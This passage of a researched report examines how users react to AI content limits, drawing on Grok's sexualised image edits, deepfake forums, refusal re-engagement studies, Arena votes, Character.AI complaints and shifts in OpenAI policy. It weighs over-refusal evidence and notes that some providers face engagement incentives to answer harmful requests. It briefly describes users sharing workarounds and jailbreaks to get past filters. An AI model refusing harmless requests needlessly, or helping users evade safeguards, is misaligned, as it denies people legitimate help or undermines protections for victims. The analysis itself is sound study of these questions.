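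The same figures could appear even if users had not changed their requests. Suppose users send 1,000 requests for bikinis and 100 for costumes, both before and after the block, and the filter stops 99% of the bikini requests and none of the costume requests. Grok then posts 10 bikini images and 100 costume images. A researcher who sees only the images would wrongly conclude that users had switched to costumes. Fontana and colleagues counted only requests that Grok granted, so their data cannot rule this out.

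Their categories don't form a scale of severity either. "More revealing" covers both an open button and something close to nudity. Removing clothes or exposing more of the body came up in 42.2% of the conversations. They call the abuse incremental mainly because users alter an ordinary photo through small edits to clothing, pose or setting. They did not measure whether each user's requests became more severe until Grok refused.

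Imitation could also cause requests to cluster. More than half of the requests in CIR's sample contained similar or repeated wording, much of it apparently copied and pasted. When Grok posts an image on a public feed, readers can see a request that worked. If thousands of people copy that request, requests will cluster at its level of severity, wherever the limit is. The craze for bikini edits in early January is probably an example, since Grok allowed much more severe edits at the time.

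Imitation can also help people find the limit. Unlike the Facebook users who could not see the thresholds for their comments, X users could read other people's threads and learn which requests Grok still fulfilled without risking a refusal. Bunching near the limit should therefore be more likely on a public feed than in a private chat, but it is also harder to distinguish from a passing trend on a public feed.

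Grok's own website had a looser limit than X and much more explicit images, which would be expected if people on X were toning down their requests to fit the limit there. But two other things could also explain the difference. People who wanted explicit material could have gone to the website, and some people may ask for milder things on X because others can see the request.

X could settle the question with its own records of granted and refused requests from before and after 14 January. Fontana and colleagues asked X for research access in late 2025, under the European Union's Digital Services Act, but X declined. Their sample allows a partial check, because it contains almost two million conversations without an image, and some of these must be requests that Grok refused in text. Counting these refusals would show how much demand lay just outside the limit, though it would miss requests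 that Grok left unanswered, because the replies page shows only conversations that Grok answered.

The episode offers little evidence that individual items near a limit get more engagement. According to Conger and colleagues, X's head of product wrote on 6 January that the site had just had its highest engagement ever, but he did not mention the images. Any popular topic could have caused a sitewide record, and the record doesn't show whether sexualised images drew more reactions than ordinary ones.

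### A small group of repeat requesters

The 1,526 abusive conversations came from 839 users, or 4.2% of the people who got an image from Grok in the sample. Of these users, 669 had one abusive conversation each. The other 170 accounted for 857 conversations, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active of them had 309, an average of 34 each.

If X had stopped each of these users after their first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 images, or 45%. The other 55% were first cases, which only a filter on requests could have stopped. The estimate assumes that stopped users don't open new accounts, and requiring a paid subscription makes opening one harder. The researchers saw only a sample of Grok's conversations, so some users who appeared once had probably made other requests that the sample missed. Repeat requesters may therefore be responsible for more than 56% of the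 abuse.

CIR also found that a few accounts made a large share of the requests on 7 January, when anyone could use the feature for free. Six of the twenty most active accounts had joined in 2025 and most were older, though CIR had suspected that people were opening new accounts to avoid being held responsible.

Nine people accounted for a fifth of the cases, so their tastes could noticeably change the 60.4% and the other percentages for types of request. Counting each user once would show whether many people ask for slightly more revealing clothes or a few people ask constantly. The same problem arose with fiction in WildChat.

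### Where refused demand can go

When Grok's account on X began to refuse requests, the easiest alternative was Grok's own website. CIR found that after the paywall, the website still produced revealing edits of photos without requiring a login or payment. Nobody has published figures for visits to the website before and after the restrictions, so the number of people who moved there from X is unknown.

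Some users stayed and complained. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*, which summarises a *WIRED* investigation, reports that the filters introduced since January appear to have reduced the undressing of real people, and that users of Reddit and deepfake forums objected to them. Others tried to disguise their requests with indirect descriptions. On 9 January, CIR's analysts took 15 minutes to find two workarounds that people were using to make sexual images of children.

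The best evidence on movement between sites concerns an earlier shock. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for such fakes, shut down. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, tracked three other forums until the end of September.

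They used a method called synthetic control. For each section of a forum devoted to sexual fakes, they found a weighted mix of its other pornographic sections that had followed the same course before the law passed, and used that mix to predict what would have happened without the two events. Activity then exceeded the prediction on all three forums:

- On the first, the section for AI fakes had 737 more posts a week than predicted and 111 more newly active contributors.
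- On 4chan's board for adult requests, there were 3,294 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% asked for a sexual fake of a real person.
- On the third, the AI category gained 103 posts a week. The categories for fakes and celebrities showed no clear change.

The law and the shutdown evidently did not reduce activity on these forums, but it is less certain that they increased it. On the first forum, the rise began in March, before the House vote and around the time British rules for online platforms took effect. 4chan was offline for much of late April and had only nine comparison boards, too few for a conventional significance test. Better image generators could also have increased activity in the AI sections over the summer without affecting ordinary pornography, and under this method that growth would have appeared as an effect of the law.

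The researchers also did not follow individual contributors from MrDeepfakes to the other sites. The first forum's gain of 111 contributors a week adds up to about 2,550 over the 23 weeks, although this may count some people twice. MrDeepfakes had only 1,880 contributors in total, according to the data the study cites. Even if all of them had moved to the first forum, they would not explain the whole increase, so some of it must be new or returning activity.

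The study tested the announcement of a law more than its enforcement, because platforms did not have to remove reported images until May 2026 and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign of removals. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of communities that make these images, found that members discussed how the act holds platforms and people who share the images liable, which leaves those who request them or teach others free to continue. The paper lists this among the gaps in accountability.

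People who leave Grok can also run a model themselves, with no provider to refuse them. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) draws on 24,105 sexual fakes collected from the same 4chan board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, shortly after X's restrictions. The fakes were made mainly with freely downloadable models, and about 56% showed non-celebrities. The study did not examine whether the board's users had come from Grok.

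The difference in scale suggests that few Grok users moved to the board. The board produced about 590 fakes a day, while Grok had posted around 200,000 sexualised images of women a day in early January. Even if former Grok users had made every fake on the board, they would have replaced only 0.3% of that output. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Cui and colleagues counted only explicit material, while many of Grok's images showed swimwear. People may also have moved to private tools or Grok's own website, where outsiders cannot count them. But much of the January demand probably depended on a free tool that people could use with one public reply, and on a joke that others were making. Many users may have stopped asking when X took the tool away.

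## After a refusal: who leaves, who rephrases and who tries again

A user who gets a refusal in a private chat can give up, ask for something milder, or press on with the same request. Requests bunch just inside a limit only if enough people ask for something milder. The most detailed evidence on which option people choose comes from Kireyev's RAW study, whose main question is the simpler one of whether a refusal makes people stop.

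### Letting chance supply the comparison

Comparing how often conversations continue after refusals and after answers overstates the effect of refusals, because people who send riskier prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. With Koala-13B, an early open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Most of that gap came from the prompts, and Kireyev estimates that the refusal accounted for about 3 points.

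A provider could run an experiment only by answering risky prompts that it would normally refuse. Companies that build products on another firm's model can't change the model's refusals.

Kireyev gets around this by using the randomness in how models write. A language model picks each word partly by chance, so it can refuse a prompt in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, ten conversations with GPT-4 Turbo opened with the same request for a parody of Disney's *Encanto* in which one character hypnotises another into acting like a dog. The model refused nine times and answered once.

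For each conversation, Kireyev recorded whether the model refused the first message and whether the user then sent another one, which counts as re-engagement. The quantity of interest is the average effect on the people who were refused:

ATT = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1]

T = 1 means the model refused. Y(1) is 1 if the user would send another message after a refusal and 0 if not, and Y(0) is defined the same way for when the model answers. Nobody can observe Y(0) in a refused conversation, so Kireyev estimates it from similar conversations in which the model answered.

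Exact duplicates are too rare to do this alone, so Kireyev trained statistical models to predict, from a prompt's text and moderation score, the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user would continue after an answer. In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, the user had a predicted 29% chance of continuing after an answer but did not continue, so that conversation counts as a loss of 0.29. The method averages these differences between predicted and actual outcomes, then corrects for prediction errors using the answered conversations whose prompts most resemble the refused ones.

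The estimate assumes that, among similar prompts, no other factor both makes a refusal more likely and makes people stop. This assumption would fail if the chatbot responded to a revealing phrase that the statistical models don't account for. For four of the seven clear losses in the table below, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal to explain away the result.

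### How many people stop

Kireyev had enough data to make precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user pool. The middle columns of the table are calculated from the study's sensitivity analysis.

| Model and log | Would continue after an answer | Continued after the refusal | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 34% | 17% | −17.4 (−28.3 to −6.5) |
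| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 (WildChat, risky) | 28% | 14% | −13.4 (−19.7 to −7.1) |
| Vicuna-33B (LMSYS) | 30% | 18% | −11.9 (−16.0 to −7.7) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 (WildChat, risky) | 31% | 21% | −9.8 (−14.8 to −4.9) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, general) | 18% | 10% | −7.6 (−12.6 to −2.7) |
| Vicuna-13B (LMSYS) | 30% | 22% | −7.1 (−12.7 to −1.4) |
| GPT-4o (WildChat, risky) | 10% | 7% | −2.9 (−4.4 to −1.5) |
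| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, risky) | 15% | 10% | −4.9 (−11.5 to +1.8) |
| Koala-13B (LMSYS) | 11% | 8% | −3.1 (−6.4 to +0.2) |
| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | 3% | 2% | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | 2% | 1% | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) |
| Llama-13B, base model (LMSYS) | 7% | 7% | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | 24% | 32% | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) |

In the first seven rows, a refusal clearly reduced re-engagement, by 2.9 to 17.4 points. Between a quarter and a half of the users who would otherwise have continued stopped after a refusal.

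The other six rows show no clear effect, but they don't rule one out. Four of the six estimates are also losses, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. GPT-4.1 mini's users almost never sent a second message even after an answer, so a refusal could hardly reduce re-engagement. The clearest null result is for the Llama base model, which had no safety training, but even that depends on how refusals are identified. With labels from a second AI judge, the estimate became a small but significant loss of 2.4 points.

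Kireyev takes the two GPT-4o rows as evidence that how much a model loses by refusing depends on who its users are, because the same model lost 7.6 points with one group and 2.9 with the other. That is plausible, but the two estimates are slightly too close to rule out chance. Chance could also explain the apparent decline across the three GPT-4 versions, whose intervals overlap widely.

All of these models date from 2023 to mid-2025, and the users were English-speaking visitors to free sites that published their chats. The method also works badly on the strictest models. Llama 2 refused 68% of the riskier prompts in its log, which left too few answered prompts to compare.

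### Stopping a conversation is not the same as leaving

In the three largest samples, about four fifths of the closely matched pairs of prompts came from the same internet address. Many people were therefore sending nearly the same prompt in several chats. Suppose someone sends a prompt in nine new chats and is refused each time, then gets an answer in the tenth and carries on. RAW would record nine conversations that ended at a refusal, although this person never left. The estimates could therefore be much too high as a measure of how many users a service loses.

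Users who send another message may still be dissatisfied. In *MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study of everyday chatbot use, participants reported that the model had failed them in 30% of conversations with follow-up prompts, compared with 12% of those with a single exchange. Kireyev argues that RAW understates how much refusals reduce satisfied use, because much of the activity after a refusal is users pressing for the same thing again. Refusals could therefore drive away fewer people than the estimates suggest but annoy more.

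Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a bank's chatbot in which about 45% of long-term abandonments followed a single failed exchange. This figure alone doesn't show that failures drove customers away, since those who stayed may have had just as many.

### What people send next

In the 13 samples, users sent 3,046 follow-up messages after refusals, which an AI judge sorted into categories. Dividing the count in each category by the roughly 22,200 refused conversations gives its approximate overall rate.

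| After the refusal, the user | Per 100 refused conversations |
|---|---|
| Sent nothing more | 86 |
| Retried or rephrased the request | 7 |
| Tried a jailbreak or otherwise escalated | 2 |
| Sent a blank message | 2 |
| Changed the subject | 1 |
| Complained | 1 |

The worked example of a heap inside a limit assumed that 40% of refused users tone down their requests. In the figures above, only about 7% retried or rephrased within the same conversation, and some of them asked for exactly the same thing. Counting retries in new chats would raise that share by an unknown amount, but unless they are very common, the heap should be much smaller than in the example.

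The blank messages explain most of the result for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only sizeable positive estimate. In that sample, 41% of the follow-ups were blank. A blank message makes the model write another reply, and in a spot check this reply frequently contained what the model had just refused. When Kireyev compared only prompts from different users, the estimate shrank to +1.9 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +7.3. The extra re-engagement thus came from persistent people and is weak evidence of how most users feel about being refused.

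Retrying can work because refusals are inconsistent. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. That is 10% after one attempt, 52% after seven and 90% after 22. Inconsistent refusals therefore stop most casual users but not the most persistent ones.

### Votes against refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these contests, using a classifier to identify refusals. Ordinary answers won 36% of their contests. Technical refusals, such as a model explaining that it has no live data, won 16%. Refusals on ethical grounds, which include safety and legality, won 8%.

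Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against an ordinary answer. Both models receive the same prompt, so the riskiness of the prompts cannot explain this gap. Longer refusals did better, as did refusals that addressed what the user had asked, though to a smaller extent.

Voters were only slightly more forgiving of refusals when the prompt was clearly sensitive. Refusals won 11% of contests over prompts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and 7% over the rest. Unflagged prompts made up 70% of those that drew an ethical refusal, and included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Pasch also gives results by type of content, but these deserve little weight because there were only 42 sexual prompts, and the rates reported for them are identical to those for violent prompts, which suggests a copying error.

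Models usually give the kind of refusal that voters punish most. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, 70% of refusals appealed to ethics and 23% gave no reason, while only 1% cited a lack of ability. Pasch's ethical category also covers refusals that give no reason, so it would include nearly all of these refusals. A provider could probably reduce the penalty by having its model claim to lack the ability, but this would be dishonest, and users with harmless requests wouldn't know what to change.

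People can dislike a refusal and still keep using the service. Arena visitors see a refusal beside another model's reply and can simply vote for that reply, whereas a user of a single chatbot has to go elsewhere for another answer. Arena voters almost never preferred a refusal to an ordinary answer, yet even in the sample where Kireyev found the largest loss, about half of the users who would have continued after an answer still continued after a refusal.

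### Complaints about Character.AI's filter

In *Caught in a Mafia Romance*, Kieserman, Mai and colleagues (2026) studied 2,078 Reddit posts by Character.AI users to learn what people wanted instead, which votes and message counts don't measure. Character.AI is a service for chatting with characters that other users have created. The company had tightened its filters over several years, presumably because many of its users were minors.

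Users complained far more often about too little sexual content than about too much, although the study gives no counts. The filter sometimes cut off a reply halfway through a scene, and one user said it blocked even cuddling and kissing. Some users shared ways to get past it and showed off the results. This is boundary probing, in which people vary their requests to find out what a system will allow.

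The imbalance in complaints doesn't prove that most users wanted a looser filter. A strict filter removes much of the material that would have upset people, so most remaining complaints will be about strictness. If Character.AI had dropped its filter, the imbalance might have reversed without any change in what users wanted.

Some posts instead complained that characters turned sexual when the user had not asked for it. Explicit material in a chat log is therefore not always a sign of user demand. A study of demand should rate what users ask for separately from what they receive.

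Kieserman and colleagues warn that tight restrictions may send users to less regulated services, but the posts don't show how many go. Some users may leave one chatbot without moving to another. One described getting bored with the duller characters after a few messages and switching between social media apps instead.

### Three kinds of people who ask again

Suppose three people ask a chatbot how to open a particular lock without its key, and it refuses all of them. One is a homeowner locked out of her shed, and the chatbot misread her request. Another is a novelist who wanted technical detail for a burglary scene but will settle for a description too vague to open a real lock. The third is a burglar who wants a working method and will keep trying until he gets it.

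The homeowner replies that she owns the shed, and the burglar falsely makes the same claim. The novelist asks how such locks work in general, and the burglar might ask that too, as the first of several innocent-looking questions. A reader can't tell these users apart if the log contains only their next message, and the judge in Kireyev's study would probably have classified all of these replies as "retried or rephrased".

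Jailbreaks are a better sign of determination, but not a reliable one. A person whose harmless story keeps triggering a filter may paste in a jailbreak from a forum, while someone with bad intentions may simply send the same prompt again. Satisfaction ratings don't help either. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found the reply, while the user's intent explained 0.04%.

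A longer record of each person's attempts would reveal more. The novelist would probably stop after getting the milder answer, while the burglar would probably keep asking for the missing detail. But the homeowner may also keep asking, since she needs the same detail, and her record on that one topic could look exactly like the burglar's.

The right response depends on who is asking. For the homeowner, the refusal was a mistake, and a question about her situation might have prevented it. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people who use chatbots for mental health support. Users whose intentions the system had misread as risky wanted it to ask before refusing. The study was small, with 53 survey responses and 16 interviews, and only 13 of the users surveyed had experienced a refusal.

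A clarifying question works less well where a lie could do great damage, because a malicious user can answer falsely. It is most useful when the honest answer changes what the person needs. A locked-out homeowner, for example, can use a locksmith's number, which is no use to a burglar.

The novelist needs only a good answer to the milder request. The limit has worked as intended, and treating the milder request as suspicious would punish the novelist for complying. A provider should still check that the answer leaves out whatever made the original request dangerous.

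The system has to give the burglar the same decision every time, even when he opens a new chat or sends a blank message. If he persists, the provider can restrict his account, which would have affected many of the repeat requesters on X. Restricting everyone who retries would mostly affect homeowners and novelists if they greatly outnumber burglars, as seems likely for most topics. Restrictions therefore make more sense after repeated attempts to get something seriously harmful than after a second request for a risqué joke.

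### Why usage data favour fewer refusals

A provider can see in its data when a refusal ends a conversation, but not whether the refusal prevented a harm such as a burglary. Even when a model gives a harmful answer, the damage usually occurs outside the chat and often to someone other than the user, so the log can look like that of any other satisfied user.

Suppose that refusals lead 10 of every 100 refused users to end a conversation they would otherwise have continued, and that each continued conversation earns the provider 10 cents. Each refusal then costs the provider 1 cent on average. If one in a million of the refused answers would have led to $100,000 of harm, each refusal also prevents an average of 10 cents of harm. The harm prevented is ten times the revenue lost, yet an experiment that turned refusals off for half the users would show higher revenue and, unless the experiment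 was enormous, no visible harm.

User ratings have the same bias, because the person who rates a refusal is the one who wanted the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people saw a mixture of true answers, false answers and statements that the AI was unable to answer. They were more satisfied with the false answers than with the refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. The refusals were about missing or conflicting information, not safety, so they did not suggest disapproval. Explaining the refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare.

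A developer that trains or selects models by user votes will favour those that refuse less, unless it corrects for users' tendency to vote against refusals. The effect on a model's overall score may be small. Ethical refusals made up 2.7% of replies in Pasch's data, and each lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, after adjustment for the models and the style of the replies. Removing them all would raise the average win rate by only about one point, though that could decide which of two closely matched models ranks higher.

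Competition for users adds to the pressure on content policies. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) used votes from the same website to model how people choose between chatbots. They found that proprietary models gave better answers but refused more, which let weaker open models compete for users with risky prompts. A proprietary provider could win some of those users by loosening its limits. Identical rules for every model would stop providers from competing this way, but could also concentrate the market among proprietary providers. The market estimates come from a model of votes on free replies, so price and habit could make real customers behave differently.

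Some of the harm does reach providers through lawsuits, regulators and bad publicity. Kieserman and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating several companion platforms when Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18. Such pressure can outweigh a large loss of engagement, but it arrives late and in response to cases that attract attention, while the engagement lost to a refusal shows up the same day.

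The commercial incentive can do some good by encouraging providers to stop refusing jokes and parodies, but engagement data also give them a reason to answer the burglar. Kireyev warns against optimising for engagement alone and asks companies that use RAW to report the harm their refusals prevent as well as the users they lose. Experts could help estimate that harm by rating a random sample of refused requests for the damage a full answer might do. The provider could then remove the refusals that drive users away without protecting anyone, and keep those that look bad only because its data leave out their benefits.

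## Policy histories: how content limits have loosened and tightened

Providers that watch engagement data and user votes have a reason to refuse less. If they act on it, limits should loosen over the years, perhaps in steps so small that nobody ever decides where the limit belongs. Policy creep is this kind of gradual change without an overall decision, and it can loosen or tighten limits. The table lists nine changes in chronological order, and its last column gives earlier events that may have contributed to them.

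| Date | Change | Direction | Possible influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Replika removes erotic role-play | Tighter | Ruling by an Italian regulator |
| Weeks later | Replika begins to restore it | Looser | Protests from users |
| February 2025 | OpenAI revises its Model Spec | Looser | New US administration |
| October 2025 | OpenAI promises erotica for adults | Looser, but never released | Rival with sexual content |
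| January 2026 | X restricts Grok's image edits | Tighter | Public scandal |
| March 2026 | OpenAI shelves its erotica plan | Limit stays | Advisers, staff and investors |
| October 2026 | OpenAI limits details of weapons and past attacks | Tighter | Violent attacks and public scrutiny |
| November 2026 | OpenAI's new usage policies take effect | Both | No single event |
| December 2026 | EU ban on nudification apps applies | Tighter | Grok's image edits |

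### Replika's reversal

In February 2023, after a ruling by Italy's data protection authority, the company behind the companion app Replika stopped its bots from engaging in erotic role-play. Many users posted on Reddit about grief and betrayal, as Fabes recounts, and moderators of the Replika forum posted suicide-prevention resources. Within weeks, the company began to restore erotic role-play.

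A regulator caused the tightening, and angry customers are the most likely cause of the reversal. Reactance theory predicts this kind of protest because people had lost something they used to have. But the company was moving back towards its old limit, not past it, so the episode is better evidence that users can undo a tightening than that they keep pushing limits outward.

It is also unclear how much of the anger was about sex. The company's chief executive later acknowledged that after the update a user's companion had changed and "its personality was gone". Someone who missed that personality might have accepted a version that kept it but declined explicit scenes. Public posts also don't show how many customers cancelled or threatened to, the number that would have mattered most to the company.

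### OpenAI's promise of erotica

In February 2025, OpenAI announced that it was changing its moderation policies to prioritize "intellectual freedom". Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, note that this came shortly after the change of US president. In July, the Trump administration announced that the federal government would sign contracts only for language models that are "truth-seeking" and "ideologically neutral". This announcement came too late to have caused the February change, though OpenAI could have anticipated the political direction. A wish to refuse fewer harmless questions would explain the change just as well.

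In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further and promised erotica for verified adults, on the principle that the company should "treat adult users like adults". OpenAI planned to release the feature in December, postponed it to the first quarter of 2026, and then shelved it without a new date, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The feature would have covered only text, judging by the headline of Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*.

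The promise may have been a response to xAI, which had given Grok a mode for generating nudity two months earlier. No public document shows that Altman had this in mind, and there may have been little deliberation to record. He announced the feature on X without telling his staff, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*.

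The reasons for shelving it are much better documented. OpenAI's advisory board on wellbeing unanimously opposed the plan, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". The age-prediction system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, which would have given access to about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. Some employees doubted that the feature fitted the company's mission, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". TechSpot connects the investors' worries to the Grok scandal and to the suicide lawsuits OpenAI already faced. If so, the same competitor may have encouraged OpenAI to loosen its limit and later deterred it from doing so.

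Engineers also faced a technical obstacle, because it was hard to get models to produce explicit material reliably after training them to avoid it. Using training data with sexual content loosened the limits on much worse material too. The models also produced scenes of bestiality and incest, which were difficult to filter out.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding anything. The news agency AFP reported in *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) that OpenAI had put the plan on hold indefinitely. In September, the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica reported in *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) that the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted explicit requests, but OpenAI had not cancelled the idea.

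The investors objected that the feature would earn little, which makes it less clear that the company acted against user demand. If demand for erotica from ChatGPT was small, a company that cared only about demand might also have shelved the feature.

### Weapons and past attacks

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced new limits on what ChatGPT will explain about violence. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will give all users less detail about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators. It will decline to piece together the course of an attack, for example by describing the weapons or explaining where the attacker obtained them, and it won't compare in detail how much harm different attacks caused. People can still ask how an attack affected its victims or how to spot warning signs. ChatGPT will also withhold practical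 information about weapons and security systems from teenagers, even if nothing suggests violent intent.

OpenAI's reasons concern harm. Its April post, *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), describes mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against officials as the background to its rules on violence. A Reuters story, carried by Deccan Chronicle as *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), also cites growing scrutiny of how AI companies detect threats. OpenAI also said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that without a figure for any earlier quarter, nobody can tell whether that number is rising.

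The limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking", so OpenAI has knowingly accepted that ChatGPT will turn away historians and journalists. That can be the right choice if the rare bad case is terrible enough, and the same reasoning justifies a wide margin in biology. But the limits also cover details that anyone can find online. A would-be attacker can look them up, so the benefit of the limits depends on how much a chatbot would help him by collecting and comparing those details. OpenAI has not published an estimate of how much.

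ChatGPT will be able to end a chat in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account after several such chats. ChatGPT will also answer more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). What it will answer will therefore depend partly on what the user asked earlier, which makes its limits harder to probe. Like Facebook's warnings, account pauses might discourage some people who would otherwise keep trying. But OpenAI has not defined a warning sign, and a crime novelist's chats could contain many of them.

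### What changed in the written rules

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect three weeks after the weapons announcement. The table compares them with the *Usage policies* of 29 October 2025.

| Subject | October 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No development, procurement or use | Same wording |
| Advice that requires a licence | No tailored advice without a professional involved | No building or offering tools that give it to others without one |
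| Security work | National security and intelligence uses need approval | Law enforcement uses need it too |
| Automation in sensitive areas | No high-stakes decisions without human review | Also covers actions such as transactions |
| Child safety | Names abuse material and grooming | Also names sextortion |
| Training competing models on OpenAI's outputs | Not in this document | Forbidden |

The usage policies' wording on weapons did not change, although ChatGPT's limits on weapons information were tightening in the same weeks. Anyone who tracked only those policies would have missed both the tightening and the dispute over erotica. Neither version lists consensual adult erotica as a prohibited use, yet ChatGPT still restricts it.

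The rule on licensed advice became looser, at least on paper. Under the 2025 wording, a tenant who asked ChatGPT for advice about her own lease was arguably breaking the rules. The new wording covers people who build or offer such tools for others. The tenant may notice no difference in practice. The law firm Baker Donelson advised clients in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that the tools would work as before under the 2025 version, and that users could still ask them such questions. OpenAI seems to have moved the written rule closer to what ChatGPT was already doing.

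OpenAI describes most of the 2026 changes as clarifications. In its *November 2026 Usage Policies update*, it gives two general reasons for revising the rules: to avoid being "overly restrictive" and to strengthen protections. The first is a reason to loosen limits and the second a reason to tighten them, but the company doesn't say which reason applies to which change.

### The EU ban

The European Union's ban on AI nudification apps, which turn ordinary photos of people into nude or sexual ones, has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Legislators added the ban to the EU's AI Act through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, and it also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Grok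 scandal is an obvious possible motive, but the timing alone does not establish it.

X had restricted revealing edits of real people almost eleven months earlier, so the law did not cause that change, but it could help keep the restriction in place. A company that tightens a limit voluntarily can loosen it again once the headlines stop and users complain, but loosening this one in the EU could now be illegal.

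### Sending the same prompts every two weeks

Announcements cover only the changes that companies choose to disclose. To look for undisclosed changes, Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly sends the same prompts to the same models. They took 401 research topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 topics from research on censorship in China. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on these topics, saved a fixed version of each, and translated the pages into Chinese.

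From July 2025, the system prompted GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek about every two weeks to repeat each Wikipedia page, and it added GPT-5 in August. It counted a reply as a refusal if it contained an error code or a phrase such as "I cannot repeat". Models are unlikely to refuse a Wikipedia page for its style because the tone is neutral.

This audit uses fixed prompts, so any change in the refusal rate must come from the system or from chance. In chat logs, the rate can also change because people ask for different things.

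Refusal rates were low, as expected for encyclopedia articles. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the time, DeepSeek 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese, and GPT-5 1.2%. On topics that are sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% of the time and GPT-5 0.4%. Chinese law requires generated content to reflect "core socialist values", which explains the gap far better than any difference in what users want.

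Dai and colleagues take the fall in refusal rate from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5 as confirmation of OpenAI's statement that GPT-5 refuses less. But most of the fall in their data seems to come from refusals that cited the length of the text, which made up 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without these, the rates are about 1.2% and 1.1%.

Length may not always have been the real reason for refusals. GPT-4.1's reply described the page on the persecution of Uyghurs as both too long and sensitive, but the model repeated more than 380 longer articles. Even so, most of the measured loosening could have little to do with content. GPT-5 was also more likely to give replies that neither declined nor repeated the text, and the audit leaves these out of its refusal rate.

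The audit also found two changes that OpenAI had not announced, both towards more refusals:

- Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. GPT-5 and OpenAI's moderation tool showed no such rise, which would be odd if the company had changed a general policy.
- In the first days of September, GPT-5's rate for abortion went from zero to 20%, and GPT-4.1's reached 30% about a week later. Texas legislators passed a bill on 3 September that allows lawsuits against people who distribute abortion pills.

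The percentages sound more dramatic than they are, because GPT-5's 20% was two pages. Across 52 categories and several systems, a few jumps will happen by chance, and there is always something in the news to match them. Dai and colleagues therefore sent some of the prompts another 100 times each. GPT-4.1 explicitly refused the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided the request the other 12, but it never refused a control page on skilled workers. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" this consistently, it would almost certainly have done so in the earlier rounds too, so something had probably changed, though the cause is unknown.

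GPT-4.1 also refused the page "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times out of 100, although it had never refused it in the regular rounds. A single attempt every two weeks can miss a page that the model often refuses.

The audit involved repeating Wikipedia, so it provides little evidence about limits on tasks such as writing erotica or explaining a weapon, where near-boundary requests are probably most common. Jordan's tests of August 2026 are more relevant because they include harmful and controversial prompts, but they measure the models at only one time. The prompts come from public test sets, so anyone could run them on the next versions to track changes.

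### The case that demand drives policy creep

People judge a request partly by comparing it with what the system already allows. Suppose a provider permits requests up to band 4 and users complain about refusals in band 5. The two bands are nearly alike, so the complaint sounds reasonable. Once the provider allows band 5, users can make the same argument about band 6. Zuckerberg made a similar point about engagement when he said that it would rise near the line wherever Facebook drew it.

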